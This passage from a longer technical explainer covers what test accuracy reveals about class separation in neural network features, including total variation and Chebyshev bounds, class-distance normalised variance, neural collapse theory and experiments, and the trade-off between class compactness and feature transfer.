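The bound is exact when no better classifier exists. For two equally common classes, the lowest possible error rate is (1 − distance)/2, which is 5% at a distance of 0.90. If a better classifier exists, the classes overlap less than the error rates suggest. *Exact upper and lower bounds on the misclassification probability* (Pinelis, 2017) gives the corresponding limits for any finite number of classes.

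### Why the errors must come from test pictures

Suppose we label pictures "cat" or "dog" by tossing a coin. The two classes then have the same distribution, so their total variation distance is 0. A large network can still memorise the labels and make no errors on the training pictures, and the formula would give a distance of 1 if we used those training error rates. On new pictures the same network is wrong half the time, and the formula correctly gives $1-0.5-0.5=0$.

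The training errors mislead because training shaped the regions to fit those very pictures. Test pictures played no part in this, so the share of them that lands in $R_i$ is a fair estimate of the probability. (Developers who try many networks and keep the one with the best test score lose some of this protection.)

The estimate still has sampling error. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so an observed error rate of 5% for one class has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. CIFAR-100 has only 100 per class, so a class with no test errors could still have a true error rate of 3%.

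### What the linear final layer adds

A network can't increase the total variation distance between classes, so a large distance in feature space doesn't show that training separated them. The network computes its features from the pixels, so every region of feature space corresponds to a set of pictures, and the classes must be at least as far apart in pixel space as they are in feature space. Even an untrained network preserves the whole distance if it gives every picture a different vector.

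Because the final layer is linear, the boundary between cat and dog is also flat. At least $1-e_{cat}$ of the cats lie on one side and at least $1-e_{dog}$ of the dogs on the other. The same holds for all pairs of classes at once. Flatness is an added restriction, because two distributions can have a distance of 1 even when no flat boundary separates them, for example if one forms a ring around the other.

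Class separation also needs to be checked on test pictures. Two ImageNet classes together have at most about 2,600 training pictures, and a ResNet-50 has 2,048 features. In that many dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate 2,600 points in general position, even if their labels are assigned at random.

### The Gaussian case

If the classes are Gaussian with a tied covariance, the error rate depends only on the Mahalanobis distance $D$ between their means. In the toy example, the squared distance between cat and dog is 16, so $D=4$.

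For equally common classes, the best rule compares the two linear scores from the Gaussian softmax. For pictures of class $i$, the score of $i$ minus the score of $j$ is itself Gaussian, with mean $D^2/2$ and standard deviation $D$. The rule errs when the difference is negative, which is $D/2$ standard deviations below its mean. The lowest possible error rate is therefore

$$e=\Phi(-D/2)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. For cats and dogs the difference has mean 8 and standard deviation 4, so the error rate is $\Phi(-2)$, or 2.28%. For cats and trucks, $D$ is 10.2 and the error rate is about one in six million.

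Turning the formula around gives the smallest $D$ that is compatible with an observed error rate:

$$D\;\ge\;2\,\Phi^{-1}(1-e)$$

This value of $D$ is a minimum because the classifier may not be the best possible one. An error rate of 5% requires a $D$ of at least 3.3, and 1% requires at least 4.7. If the two classes have different error rates, $e_i$ and $e_j$, the minimum is $\Phi^{-1}(1-e_i)+\Phi^{-1}(1-e_j)$, which is 4.0 for rates of 5% and 1%.

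This reading of accuracy depends entirely on the Gaussian assumption.

### Accurate classification with misplaced means

Suppose a network has one feature. Its value is +1 for 99% of class A pictures and −200 for the remaining 1%. For class B, it is −1 for 99% of pictures and +200 for the remaining 1%. A threshold at zero classifies 99% of the pictures correctly.

The mean of class A is $0.99\times1-0.01\times200=-1.01$ and the mean of class B is +1.01, so each mean lies on the wrong side of the threshold. An ordinary class-A picture, at +1, is 0.01 away from the mean of B and 2.01 away from the mean of A, so a nearest-mean rule assigns it to B. The rule gets only the extreme pictures right, so it is wrong 99% of the time.

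The standard deviation of each class is 20, so $D$ is 0.10, whereas the Gaussian formula would give 4.7 or more. If the extreme values were −99 and +99, both means and $D$ would be 0, and accuracy would still be 99%. So without an assumption about the shape of the classes, accuracy doesn't guarantee any minimum distance between the means.

Real features are unlikely to be this extreme. For the ResNet of Lee and colleagues, classifying inputs by the nearest class mean in Mahalanobis distance was as accurate as using the softmax. This rules out such a failure in that network, though the softmax accuracy alone would not have been enough to do so.

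Good test accuracy also doesn't show what shape the clusters have. *Variational Classification* (Dhuliawala, Sachan and Allen, 2023) compares the class distributions that features actually follow with those a softmax layer would need to give correct probabilities, and finds that the two can differ considerably. If every picture has one correct label, the usual training loss is lowest when all pictures of a class share a single feature vector, whatever distribution the softmax layer would need. Dhuliawala and colleagues also added a term to the loss that pulls each class towards a chosen distribution. Accuracy stayed about the same, so two networks can be about equally accurate but have clusters of different shapes.

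### Overlapping pairs behind a good average

Papers usually report one accuracy for all classes together, but the total variation bound requires the error rates of the two classes in question. If $K$ classes are equally common and the overall error rate is $e$, the error rates of the separate classes add up to $Ke$. In the worst case all the errors fall on one pair, so the overall accuracy only guarantees

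$$TV(P_i,P_j)\;\ge\;1-Ke$$

This bound can still be useful for ten classes. The ResNet of Lee and colleagues had 93.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so every pair of classes has a distance of at least $1-0.63=0.37$.

With 1,000 classes, even 99% accuracy doesn't guarantee that all the classes are separated. Suppose ten pairs of classes coincide completely and the network classifies the other 980 classes perfectly. It can only guess between the two classes in each coinciding pair, so it misclassifies half of the pictures in those 20 classes, or 1% of all pictures. Lee and colleagues measured 78.3% accuracy on CIFAR-100, which would be possible even with 21 coinciding pairs.

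Averaging a measure of separation over all pairs of classes hides overlapping pairs even more than test accuracy does. A thousand classes form 499,500 pairs, so if ten of those pairs have a total variation distance of 0 and all the others have 1, the average is 0.99998.

The remedy is to check each pair of classes separately. For classes $i$ and $j$, let $a$ be the share of class $i$'s test pictures that score higher for $j$ than for $i$, and let $b$ be the share of class $j$'s test pictures that score higher for $i$ than for $j$. The distance is then at least $1-a-b$. This bound is never worse than the one from the full error rates, because it leaves out errors towards other classes. With few test pictures per class, the lowest of half a million such estimates will be too low, so a suspicious pair is worth checking again with new pictures.

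### From means and covariances to accuracy

We can also ask the opposite question: if we know the means and covariances, how accurate must a classifier be? The mean and variance of a single feature limit how much of a class can lie far from its mean. The one-sided Chebyshev inequality, also called Cantelli's inequality, states that the share of any distribution that lies $t$ or more standard deviations above its mean is at most

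$$\frac{1}{1+t^2}$$

To apply the bound to two classes, we project every vector onto the direction perpendicular to the Gaussian rule's flat boundary. Each mean is then $t = D/2$ standard deviations from the boundary. For cats and dogs $t$ is 2, so at most 20% of either class can lie on the wrong side, whatever the shapes of the clusters. If the clusters are Gaussian, the figure is 2.28%.

The 20% is attainable. If 20% of a class's pictures are exactly 2 standard deviations above the mean and the other 80% are half a standard deviation below it, the class has the right mean and variance, and that 20% reaches the boundary. In the example with the misplaced means, $t$ is 0.05 and the inequality allows an error rate of up to 99.7%, close to the 99% that occurs.

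For each accuracy, the table lists the smallest $D$ that two Gaussian classes can have and the $D$ that guarantees that accuracy for two classes of any shape. In both columns, the two classes share a covariance.

| Accuracy | Smallest $D$ if Gaussian | $D$ that guarantees it for any shape |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| 95% | 3.3 | 8.7 |
| 99% | 4.7 | 19.9 |
| 99.9% | 6.2 | 63.2 |

The inequality requires the variance of the class itself, not the tied variance. If the variance were 2 for cats and 0 for dogs, the tied variance would still average to 1, but $t$ would be only 1.4 for cats, and up to a third of them could lie on the wrong side.

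With more than two classes, an image can be assigned to any of several wrong classes. The simplest upper bound on the total error rate is the sum of the pairwise error rates for those classes. For ten Gaussian classes with $D=4$ between every pair, this bound is $9\times2.28\%$, or about 20.5%. For 1,000 such classes, the sum is far above 100%, so the bound is not useful.

Predicting test accuracy also requires means and covariances measured on pictures outside the training set. *Beyond cross-entropy* (Ali, Migliorati and colleagues, 2020) trained networks to send each class to its own round Gaussian, with all the means equally far apart. The targets had a $D$ of about 99. If the test pictures had matched these targets, even the one-sided Chebyshev inequality would have limited the error rate with ten classes to 0.4%. The test accuracy of a ResNet-18 was 99.6% on MNIST, a set of handwritten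 digits, but only 83.0% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 test pictures therefore cannot have had the means and covariances that the training aimed for.

### Class-distance normalised variance

Full covariances are hard to estimate, so some theorists use a cruder ratio. Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, define the class-distance normalised variance (CDNV) of two classes as

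$$V_{ij}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}_i+\mathrm{Var}_j}{2\,\|\mu_i-\mu_j\|^2}$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_i$ is the average squared distance of class $i$ from its mean, added up over all directions. Distances here are ordinary ones. The toy classes each have a variance of $1+0.25=1.25$, so the CDNV is $1.25/16=0.078$ for cat and dog and $1.25/29=0.043$ for cat and truck. (Later papers by Galanti and his co-authors use the variance of only one class or leave out the 2, so published values can differ by a factor of two.)

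The ratio limits the error of the nearest-mean rule. If $k$ classes are equally common and we estimate each mean from $n$ labelled pictures, the expected error rate is at most

$$16\,(k-1)\Big(1+\frac1n\Big)\,\overline V$$

where $\overline V$ is the average over all pairs. The proof observes that a picture can end up nearer to the wrong mean only if it lies at least a quarter of the gap between the means away from its own mean, or if the errors in the two estimated means add up to at least half the gap. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can greatly exceed its average, makes both events rare when the variance is small compared with the squared gap.

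The constants in this limit are large. For cat and dog with exactly known means, the limit on the error rate is $16\times0.078$, or 125%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%. To guarantee an error rate below 5% for two classes, the CDNV must be below about 0.003.

Assumptions about the clusters' shape make the bound much tighter. If the clusters are spherically symmetric in $p$ dimensions, only $1/p$ of the variance lies along the line between the means, and the bound becomes $16(k-1)(1/p+1/n)\overline V$. For round Gaussian clusters, Galanti and colleagues prove a bound that shrinks exponentially as $p/V$ grows. For these clusters $p/V$ equals $D^2$, and their proof, much like the formula $\Phi(-D/2)$, uses the Gaussian tail beyond roughly half the distance between the means.

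In a follow-up paper, *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers*, Galanti, György and Hutter (2022) call their bounds "typically loose" and give an example. Suppose each class lies on a circle around its mean, with a radius of a quarter of the distance between the means. The nearest-mean rule then classifies every point correctly, but the CDNV is 1/16 and the general 2021 bound on the error rate is 100%.

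The follow-up also points out that the average CDNV over many classes can be infinite while the error rate is tiny, because the ratio grows without bound as two class means approach each other. In the example with 1,000 classes, the ten coinciding pairs lower accuracy by one percentage point but would make the average CDNV infinite.

### Counting only the variance that matters

Most of the looseness comes from variance in directions that don't help tell the two classes apart. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Luthra, Yang and Galanti, 2025) therefore introduces a directional CDNV, $\tilde V_{ij}$, which is the variance of class $i$ along the line between the two class means, divided by the squared distance between them. For two classes with $m \geq 10$ labelled images each, the error rate is at most $14$ times the average $\tilde V$ plus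 $28.5/m$ times the average $V$. The ordinary CDNV, $V$, appears only in the second term, which accounts for error in estimating the means and vanishes as $m$ grows.

Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, reduced the factor of 14 to 4. They proved that no bound based on the variance alone can use a smaller factor, because a two-point distribution like the one above reaches the limit set by the one-sided Chebyshev inequality. For cat and dog, the variance along the line is 1 and the squared gap is 16, so $\tilde V$ is 0.0625. With many labelled pictures, the successive limits on the error rate are 125%, 88% and 25%. The 25% comes from a simplified form of $4\tilde V/(1+4\tilde V)$, which gives the earlier 20%.

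These limits apply to ordinary distance. For cat and truck, the exact form gives 4.6%. The same inequality with Mahalanobis distance gives a lower figure, 3.7%, because the line between the means is not the best direction for separating these two classes. The best linear rule makes no more errors than the nearest-mean rule, so a small CDNV of either kind also guarantees that a linear layer can classify well.

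High accuracy does not imply a low CDNV. The one-feature example with the misplaced means has an accuracy of 99% and a CDNV of 98. Luthra and colleagues found a similar pattern in real networks, which they trained on unlabelled pictures from 100 ImageNet classes with four methods. The directional CDNV fell from between 0.5 and 2 to between about 0.03 and 0.13, while the ordinary CDNV fell only modestly, so the classes became easier to separate without becoming compact. The researchers also classified random pairs of classes with ready-made networks. With moderate numbers of labelled pictures, their new bound fell below 50%, the error rate of guessing, while the bound from 2025 stayed above it. *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?* (2026) uses both ratios in a bound of this type to study how a regulariser, an extra term in the training objective, affects learning from few labels.

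### The claim that survives

If a classifier has low error rates $e_i$ and $e_j$ on fresh pictures from two classes, the distributions of their features overlap by at most $e_i+e_j$, and a flat boundary separates nearly all of one class from nearly all of the other. This applies to pictures drawn in the same way as the test pictures.

A classifier can have good test accuracy even when its class clusters are very wide. Suppose two Gaussian classes, cats and dogs, have 512 features and the best possible error rate is 5%, which makes the squared distance between their means 10.8. A cat's average squared distance is 512 to the cat mean and 523 to the dog mean. The classifier is right 95% of the time because this small difference is reliable, even though cats lie far from the cat mean. Networks often pull each class together late in training, which is called neural collapse, but that has to be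 measured separately.

The claim also does not cover inputs from outside the known classes. The regions $R_i$ fill the whole feature space, so a bicycle's feature vector falls into one of them too. The test set contained no bicycles, so its error rates would be the same whether bicycle vectors lay far outside every cluster or right at the truck mean.

*How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) analyses where the features of new classes fall in a simplified case, a two-layer network after one step of training. If the network assigns two new classes to different training classes, their features separate better the more the new pictures resemble the training data. If it assigns both to the same training class, greater resemblance makes them harder to tell apart. So a network that classifies both bicycles and motorbikes as trucks could place their features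 close together, even if it separates trucks from cats well.

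## Measuring how compact and how far apart the clusters are

A classifier can have high test accuracy whether its clusters are tight or wide, so we have to measure compactness directly. The result depends on which images we use, because training can pull the features of a class's training images almost to a single point while the features of new images from the same class stay spread out.

### Within-class and between-class scatter

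The within-class scatter $\Sigma_W$ is the tied covariance, computed on whichever images we want to measure. The between-class scatter is the covariance of the $C$ class means around their average $\mu_G$:

$$\Sigma_B=\frac1C\sum_c(\mu_c-\mu_G)(\mu_c-\mu_G)^\top$$

In the toy example, the within-class scatter is diag(1, 0.25) and the between-class scatter is diag(2.67, 5.56).

Two ratios are in common use, and both are smaller for more compact clusters:

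$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_W}{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_B}=\frac{1.25}{8.22}=0.15\qquad\qquad \frac{\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^\dagger\big)}{C}=\frac{1/2.67+0.25/5.56}{3}=0.14$$

Here tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and † marks the pseudo-inverse. (The class-distance normalised variance makes a similar comparison for one pair of classes.)

The two ratios are close here, but they can differ greatly. If we multiply the second feature by 10, the first ratio falls to 0.05 and the second ratio doesn't change. If we add a third feature with a variance of 100 within every class and the same mean for all classes, the first ratio jumps to 12.3. The second ratio stays at 0.14, because the pseudo-inverse gives no weight to directions in which the class means don't differ. Both ratios appear in papers as measures of "variability collapse", so it helps to check which one a paper uses.

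The second ratio also depends on the number of classes. Suppose the within-class variance is the same multiple of the between-class variance in every direction in which the means differ. With $C$ classes and a ratio of $q$, the average squared Mahalanobis distance between two means is then $2(C-1)/q$. At a ratio of 1, this average is 18 for ten classes and 1,998 for 1,000, so the clusters can overlap somewhat in the first case and hardly at all in the second.

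### Why to use held-out images

Training arranges the feature vectors of the training images in a way that lowers the loss, but the vectors of new images may not end up arranged the same way. Suppose that, in one direction, the vectors of training cats have a standard deviation of 0.1 and those of new cats have a standard deviation of 0.5 around the same mean. If the covariance is fitted to the training cats, this direction adds an average of 1 to the squared Mahalanobis distance of a training cat and 25 to that of a new cat, so ordinary new cats would look like outliers.

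At least three quantities are therefore worth measuring on held-out images: the within-class scatter, its ratio to the between-class scatter, and the shift of each class mean. The shift matters because the average squared distance of a class's new images from its training mean is their variance around their own mean plus the squared shift. If new cats centre on (1.5, 0) instead of (2, 0) but are as spread out as the training cats, their average squared distance rises by 0.25. A ratio computed around the means of the held-out images would miss this increase.

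### The four properties of neural collapse

The best-known measurements of compactness come from Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. The "terminal phase" begins when a network classifies essentially all its training images correctly. Developers often continue training past this point, because the loss can still fall as the network becomes more confident. Papyan and colleagues found that the training features then approach a simple, symmetric arrangement, which they called neural collapse. If $m_c=\mu_c-\mu_G$ is the centred mean of class $c$, the arrangement has four properties:

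1. The spread within classes vanishes: $\Sigma_W\to0$.
2. The centred means approach equal lengths and equal angles: $\|m_c\|-\|m_k\|\to0$ and $\cos(m_c,m_k)\to-\frac{1}{C-1}$ for every pair of different classes.
3. The final layer's weight vectors line up with the centred means: $\frac{w_c}{\|W\|}-\frac{m_c}{\|M\|}\to0$, where $\|W\|$ and $\|M\|$ are the root of the summed squares of all weight vectors and all centred means.
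4. The network's decision approaches the nearest-mean rule: $\arg\max_c(w_c\cdot z+b_c)\to\arg\min_c\|z-\mu_c\|$.

The fourth property follows from the second and third if the constants $b_c$ cancel the effect of $\mu_G$. As with the Gaussian softmax, the quadratic term of the squared distance is the same for every class. When the centred means have equal lengths, $\|m_c\|^2$ is also the same for every class, so the nearest mean is the one with the largest $m_c\cdot(z-\mu_G)$. Since $w_c$ is proportional to $m_c$, that class also has the highest score.

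### The symmetric arrangement

With three classes the cosine is −1/2, so the centred means point 120 degrees apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle seen from its centre. The toy example differs noticeably from this, with centred means of lengths 2.6, 2.6 and 3.3, and angles of 100 degrees between cat and dog and 130 degrees between truck and either of the others. Moving the truck mean from (0, 5) to (0, 3.46) would make the triangle equilateral.

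No larger common angle is possible. If every pair among $C$ unit vectors has cosine $a$, the squared length of their sum is $C+C(C-1)a$. This cannot be negative, so $a$ is at least $-1/(C-1)$. The largest angle is therefore 96.4 degrees for ten classes and 90.06 degrees for 1,000. A fully collapsed network places every pair of classes equally far apart, so it would no longer place cats closer to dogs than to trucks.

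The arrangement requires at least $C-1$ dimensions, because the centred means sum to zero but satisfy no other linear relation. A ViT-B/16 has 768 features, so it can form the arrangement for at most 769 classes and cannot collapse in this way on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, which is enough for ImageNet.

### What the experiments measured

Papyan and colleagues trained three families of convolutional networks (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven datasets, from MNIST to a version of ImageNet with 600 images per class. They tried 25 learning rates for each combination of network and dataset, or 10 on ImageNet, for a total of 480 networks. They trained each network for 350 passes through the data, or 300 on ImageNet, without the usual random crops and flips. For each of the 21 combinations, they analysed the network with the lowest test error at the end of training.

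The second scatter ratio fell during training, even after the training error had reached zero, but how far it fell depended on the dataset. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) points out that it ended at around 0.0001 on MNIST but above 1 on ImageNet. The paper predicts that the spread will persist in current large-scale training, which uses more images per class and randomly alters them. Under the simplifying assumption above, a ratio of 1 would still put the 1,000 class means about 45 standard deviations apart on average, so the ImageNet training clusters could be well separated without having collapsed. Some detectors, including *MahaVar*, build on the trend towards collapse because it appears well before collapse is complete.

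Papyan and colleagues also argued that collapse improves test accuracy. From the first pass with zero training error to the last pass, accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 combinations, with a median gain of 0.35 percentage points. It fell for DenseNet on CIFAR-100 and for two of the three networks on ImageNet, where DenseNet dropped from 65.0% to 62.4%. The comparison favours the last pass because they chose the learning rates based on the test error at that point. Even a fair comparison would show only that accuracy and collapse increased together.

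### Why collapse arises

Most of the theory replaces the network with a simpler problem, the unconstrained features model. It ignores the images and lets the feature vector $z_i$ of each training image be any vector at all. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, studied the minimum of

$$\frac1N\sum_i \ell(Wz_i+b,\,y_i)+\frac{\lambda_W}{2}\|W\|^2+\frac{\lambda_Z}{2}\sum_i\|z_i\|^2+\frac{\lambda_b}{2}\|b\|^2$$

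where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the softmax assigns to the correct class. The other terms penalise large weights, features and constants, much as weight decay penalises large weights in ordinary training.

Each class shrinks to a point because replacing its vectors with their mean lowers the penalty on the features, unless the vectors were already equal. The replacement cannot raise the average loss, since the scores are linear in $z$ and the loss is convex in the scores. In the toy example, the average squared length of the cat vectors falls from 5.25 to 4, and the difference of 1.25 is the within-class variance.

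Zhu and colleagues proved that every global minimum also has the symmetric means and the aligned weights, if all classes have the same number of images and there are at least as many features as classes. (They call the second condition necessary, but the geometry needs one dimension fewer than the number of classes. For example, three vectors at 120 degrees fit in a plane.) If there are more features than classes, the problem also has no other local minima, so gradient descent from a random start almost surely reaches a collapsed solution. Features from ReLU units can't be negative, but they can still have this geometry, because adding the same vector to all features can make them non-negative and the constants $b_c$ can compensate for the shift.

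The model does not include the images, so it predicts collapse even when the labels are random. Zhu and colleagues observed this collapse in real networks with enough parameters, so training clusters can be compact but meaningless.

### What newer theory adds

The features in a real network can't be placed freely, because earlier layers must compute them from the images, and weight decay penalizes those layers' weights. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, showed that this penalty becomes negligible for some deep networks. A residual network adds a small change to its input in each block. Suppose such a network must multiply a single input number by $e^a$. With $L$ blocks that each multiply by $1+a/L$, the product approaches $e^a$ as $L$ grows, while the sum of the squared weights, $L\times(a/L)^2=a^2/L$,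 approaches zero. A deeper network can therefore compute the same function with a smaller total penalty.

Súkeník and colleagues proved that, for ResNets and transformers with one linear layer per block, all global minima are approximately collapsed on the training data. The distance from exact collapse shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt L$. The proof assumes balanced classes and no duplicate training images. When they trained networks with 2 to 34 blocks on two image datasets and one film-review dataset, the deeper networks collapsed more.

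The argument is weaker for blocks with two linear layers, which are more common in practice. Each block then multiplies by $1+x^2$, so $x$ must be $\sqrt{a/L}$, and the sum of squares no longer shrinks with depth. The theorem still holds if developers reduce the weight decay of the earlier layers as they add blocks. With constant weight decay, the general case is open, and Súkeník and colleagues give a dataset on which such networks don't approach collapse.

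A theorem about minima also doesn't tell us where training ends up. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, trained about 3,900 small networks and found that the result depends on a detail of weight decay. Adam and AdamW are two popular training algorithms that rescale the step for each weight. Adam adds the weight-decay term to the gradient before rescaling, whereas AdamW shrinks the weights separately. For a ResNet9 on pictures of clothing, the results at the end of training were:

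| Algorithm | Second scatter ratio | Mismatch between weights and means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient descent with momentum | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Adam | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| AdamW | 0.20 | 0.78 |

Zhao and colleagues explain the difference through the sum of the weight vectors. In a collapsed network this sum must be zero, because the centred means sum to zero and the weights are proportional to them. The softmax probabilities add up to 1, so the gradients of the loss for the different weight vectors cancel when added. In plain gradient descent, only weight decay then changes the sum, shrinking it exponentially. If an algorithm uses only the sign of each gradient entry, the gradients no longer cancel. With ten classes, one weight vector moves one way and nine move the other, so every step pushes the sum by eight units. For a simplified version of AdamW with the features held fixed, Zhao and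 colleagues proved that the sum never returns to zero.

AdamW can still produce compact clusters. In the AdamW run with the best-aligned weights, the scatter ratio was only 0.01, although the weights still did not match the class means. So the four properties need not appear together. The nearest-mean property held whenever training accuracy was close to 100%, whether or not the others did, which makes it poor evidence of collapse. When Zhao and colleagues moved in steps from AdamW to Adam on MNIST, keeping the total weight decay fixed, collapse increased smoothly but validation accuracy hardly changed.

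### Collapse on training images but not on new ones

Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, distinguished collapse on the training images from two possible forms of collapse on new images. In the strong form, every new image lands exactly on the point of its correct class. In the weak form, every new image lands exactly on one of the $C$ points, possibly the wrong one. Both definitions require the collapse to appear for any number of training images, as it does on the training set. This makes the strong form practically impossible, because a network trained on ten images would have to classify new images as accurately as possible.

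They trained ResNet, DenseNet and VGG networks on five datasets until the training loss was nearly zero, then measured the first scatter ratio. On test images the ratio never became negligible in either form, and it was much larger than on training images. Some training sets did not fully collapse either, for example CIFAR-10 with a VGG network.

The two ratios can also move in opposite directions. When Hui and colleagues increased the number of CIFAR-10 training images for a ResNet-18 from 12,500 to 50,000, the clusters of test images became more compact and the clusters of training images became less compact. They stopped each run at the same small training loss, and they expect the training ratio to reach zero for any training set size if training continues long enough. In practice training always stops, so a low training ratio may reflect a small training set.

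Galanti, György and Hutter had argued in 2021 that collapse carries over to new images when there are enough training images. Their disagreement with Hui and colleagues is mostly about what counts as collapse. Both groups found that the spread of new images falls as the training set grows, but Hui and colleagues don't call this collapse because some spread remains at any fixed training set size.

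Later theory also suggests that good test accuracy depends more on the data than on collapse. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) proves that if the classes are well separated in the input data, training can produce both nearly collapsed training features and a small test error. *CÆNL* (2026) summarises an analysis of shallow networks by Hong and Ling, which found that collapse can occur with poor test accuracy when the signal that distinguishes the classes is weak.

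### Losses that separate classes more and transfer worse

The choice of loss can change the compactness of the clusters far more than it changes accuracy. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with nine losses, eight networks for each. They measured class separation as

$$R^2=1-\frac{\bar d_{\text{within}}}{\bar d_{\text{total}}}$$

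where $\bar d_{\text{within}}$ is the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine) between two images of the same class, and $\bar d_{\text{total}}$ is the average between any two images. $R^2$ is 1 if all vectors of a class point in the same direction and the classes differ, and 0 if the classes are no more alike inside than outside. The toy example has an $R^2$ of 0.90.

To test how well the features transfer, Kornblith and colleagues froze each network and trained a new linear classifier on its features for other datasets. Five of the nine losses show the pattern:

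| Loss | ImageNet accuracy | $R^2$ on training images | CIFAR-100 | Car models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary softmax | 77.0% | 0.35 | 76.9% | 60.3% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.42 | 75.2% | 54.8% |
| Penalty on large scores | 77.7% | 0.60 | 72.3% | 48.3% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.64 | 71.3% | 36.7% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.85 | 56.3% | 15.3% |

Label smoothing trains the network to be slightly less than 100% confident, and the cosine softmax computes scores from directions alone. Across all nine losses, class separation and average transfer accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.93.

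These losses differ in many ways, so Kornblith and colleagues also varied a single setting, the temperature that scales the cosine softmax's scores. Raising it from 0.04 to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at 77.6%, but $R^2$ rose from 0.56 to 0.77 and accuracy on car models fell from 45.1% to 25.7%. This is stronger evidence for the trade-off than the comparison of the nine losses.

This is probably because the variation within a class contains the information needed to tell new classes apart. If a network maps all sports cars to nearly the same vector, no linear classifier can recover the model of the car. In an extreme case, Hui and colleagues trained a network only to distinguish animals from vehicles, then fine-tuned it on the eight original CIFAR-10 classes in these groups. Starting from more collapsed training features led to lower accuracy.

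Greater class separation lowers accuracy mostly when the classes are new and the features are frozen. It helped slightly on a dataset of 37 cat and dog breeds, 25 of which are also ImageNet classes. When Kornblith and colleagues retrained the whole network on each new dataset, average accuracy was between 85.1% and 86.4% for all nine losses. The choice of loss had mainly affected the last few layers, which this retraining changes anyway.

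These results are compatible with the bounds of Galanti and colleagues, in which low variance makes it easier to learn a class from few images, because those bounds apply to the variance of the new classes. Kornblith and colleagues measured the compactness of the training classes, and a network can compress those without making new classes any more distinct.

### Overspecialised features in pretrained networks

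Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, asked whether the geometry of the training classes can be used to predict how well the features transfer to new classes. They measured effective dimension, which is roughly the number of directions in which a class varies, and utility, which ranges from 0 to 1 and approaches 0 as the classes shrink to points. Both measures give most weight to the images that matter for separating the classes. Low values of both indicate that the features are overspecialised for the training classes.

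They first trained networks on CIFAR-10 with many settings. All the networks had over 99% training accuracy and 88% to 95% test accuracy, but they differed widely in how well a linear classifier on their frozen features could learn new classes. Both measures predicted this consistently, while test accuracy and the usual neural-collapse ratios predicted it less strongly or less consistently.

The practical test used 20 ImageNet architectures for which the software library PyTorch offers an older and a newer set of weights. The newer weights always have higher ImageNet accuracy. For one RegNet, a convolutional network, they raised it from 77.0% to 79.7%, but the effective dimension fell from 11.4 to 9.2 and transfer accuracy on car models fell from 54.0% to 40.5%. In the published results, the two measures gave a clear prediction for 14 architectures, and in 13 of them the prediction was that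 the older weights would transfer better. Over nine transfer datasets, the predictions were right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. Chou and colleagues report that choosing by ImageNet accuracy was right 37% of the time, apparently across all 20 architectures. On the same 126 comparisons, it would have been right about a third of the time.

The predictions were much worse for the largest vision transformers. For ViT-H/14, the measures predicted that the older weights would do better, but they did so on only one of the nine datasets. The link also did not extend to known classes in changed conditions. On noisy or otherwise corrupted CIFAR-10 images, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor.

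## What the clusters show about meaning

Training clusters can be compact even when the labels are random, so compactness is not evidence that a cluster means anything. To find out how closely the "cat" cluster corresponds to cats, we have to look at which images it contains and which classes lie near it.

### Three readings of a cluster

A class cluster could track any of three things:

1. The label: the cluster contains whatever images the training set labels "cat".
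2. The visual features that predict the label: it contains images with fur and pointed ears, or with sofas if most of the training cats sit on one.
3. The human concept: it contains cats in any setting and nothing else.

The readings agree on ordinary training images, so a test needs labels or images on which they disagree. Suppose nearly all the training cats sit on sofas:

| Test | Cluster tracks the label | Cluster tracks features | Cluster tracks the concept |
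| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Split the cats at random into "cat 1" and "cat 2", then retrain | Two clusters of training images | One cluster | One cluster |
| Show a new picture of an empty sofa | No prediction | Inside the cat cluster | Outside |
| Show a new picture of a cat on grass | No prediction | Outside | Inside |

A new picture counts as inside the cat cluster if its squared distance to the cat mean is typical of held-out pictures of ordinary cats. The label reading makes no prediction for new pictures, because the network receives only their pixels and not their labels. For the same reason, the cluster can match the concept of a cat only as far as some set of visual features does, so the third reading is a matter of degree.

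Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, ran the first test on CIFAR-10. They split each class randomly in two, giving 20 labels. Early in training, the features of the training images formed ten clusters that matched the original classes. Later the features also separated by random label, but the two halves of each class stayed closer to each other than to other classes. Training clusters therefore depend on both the labels and the content of the images.

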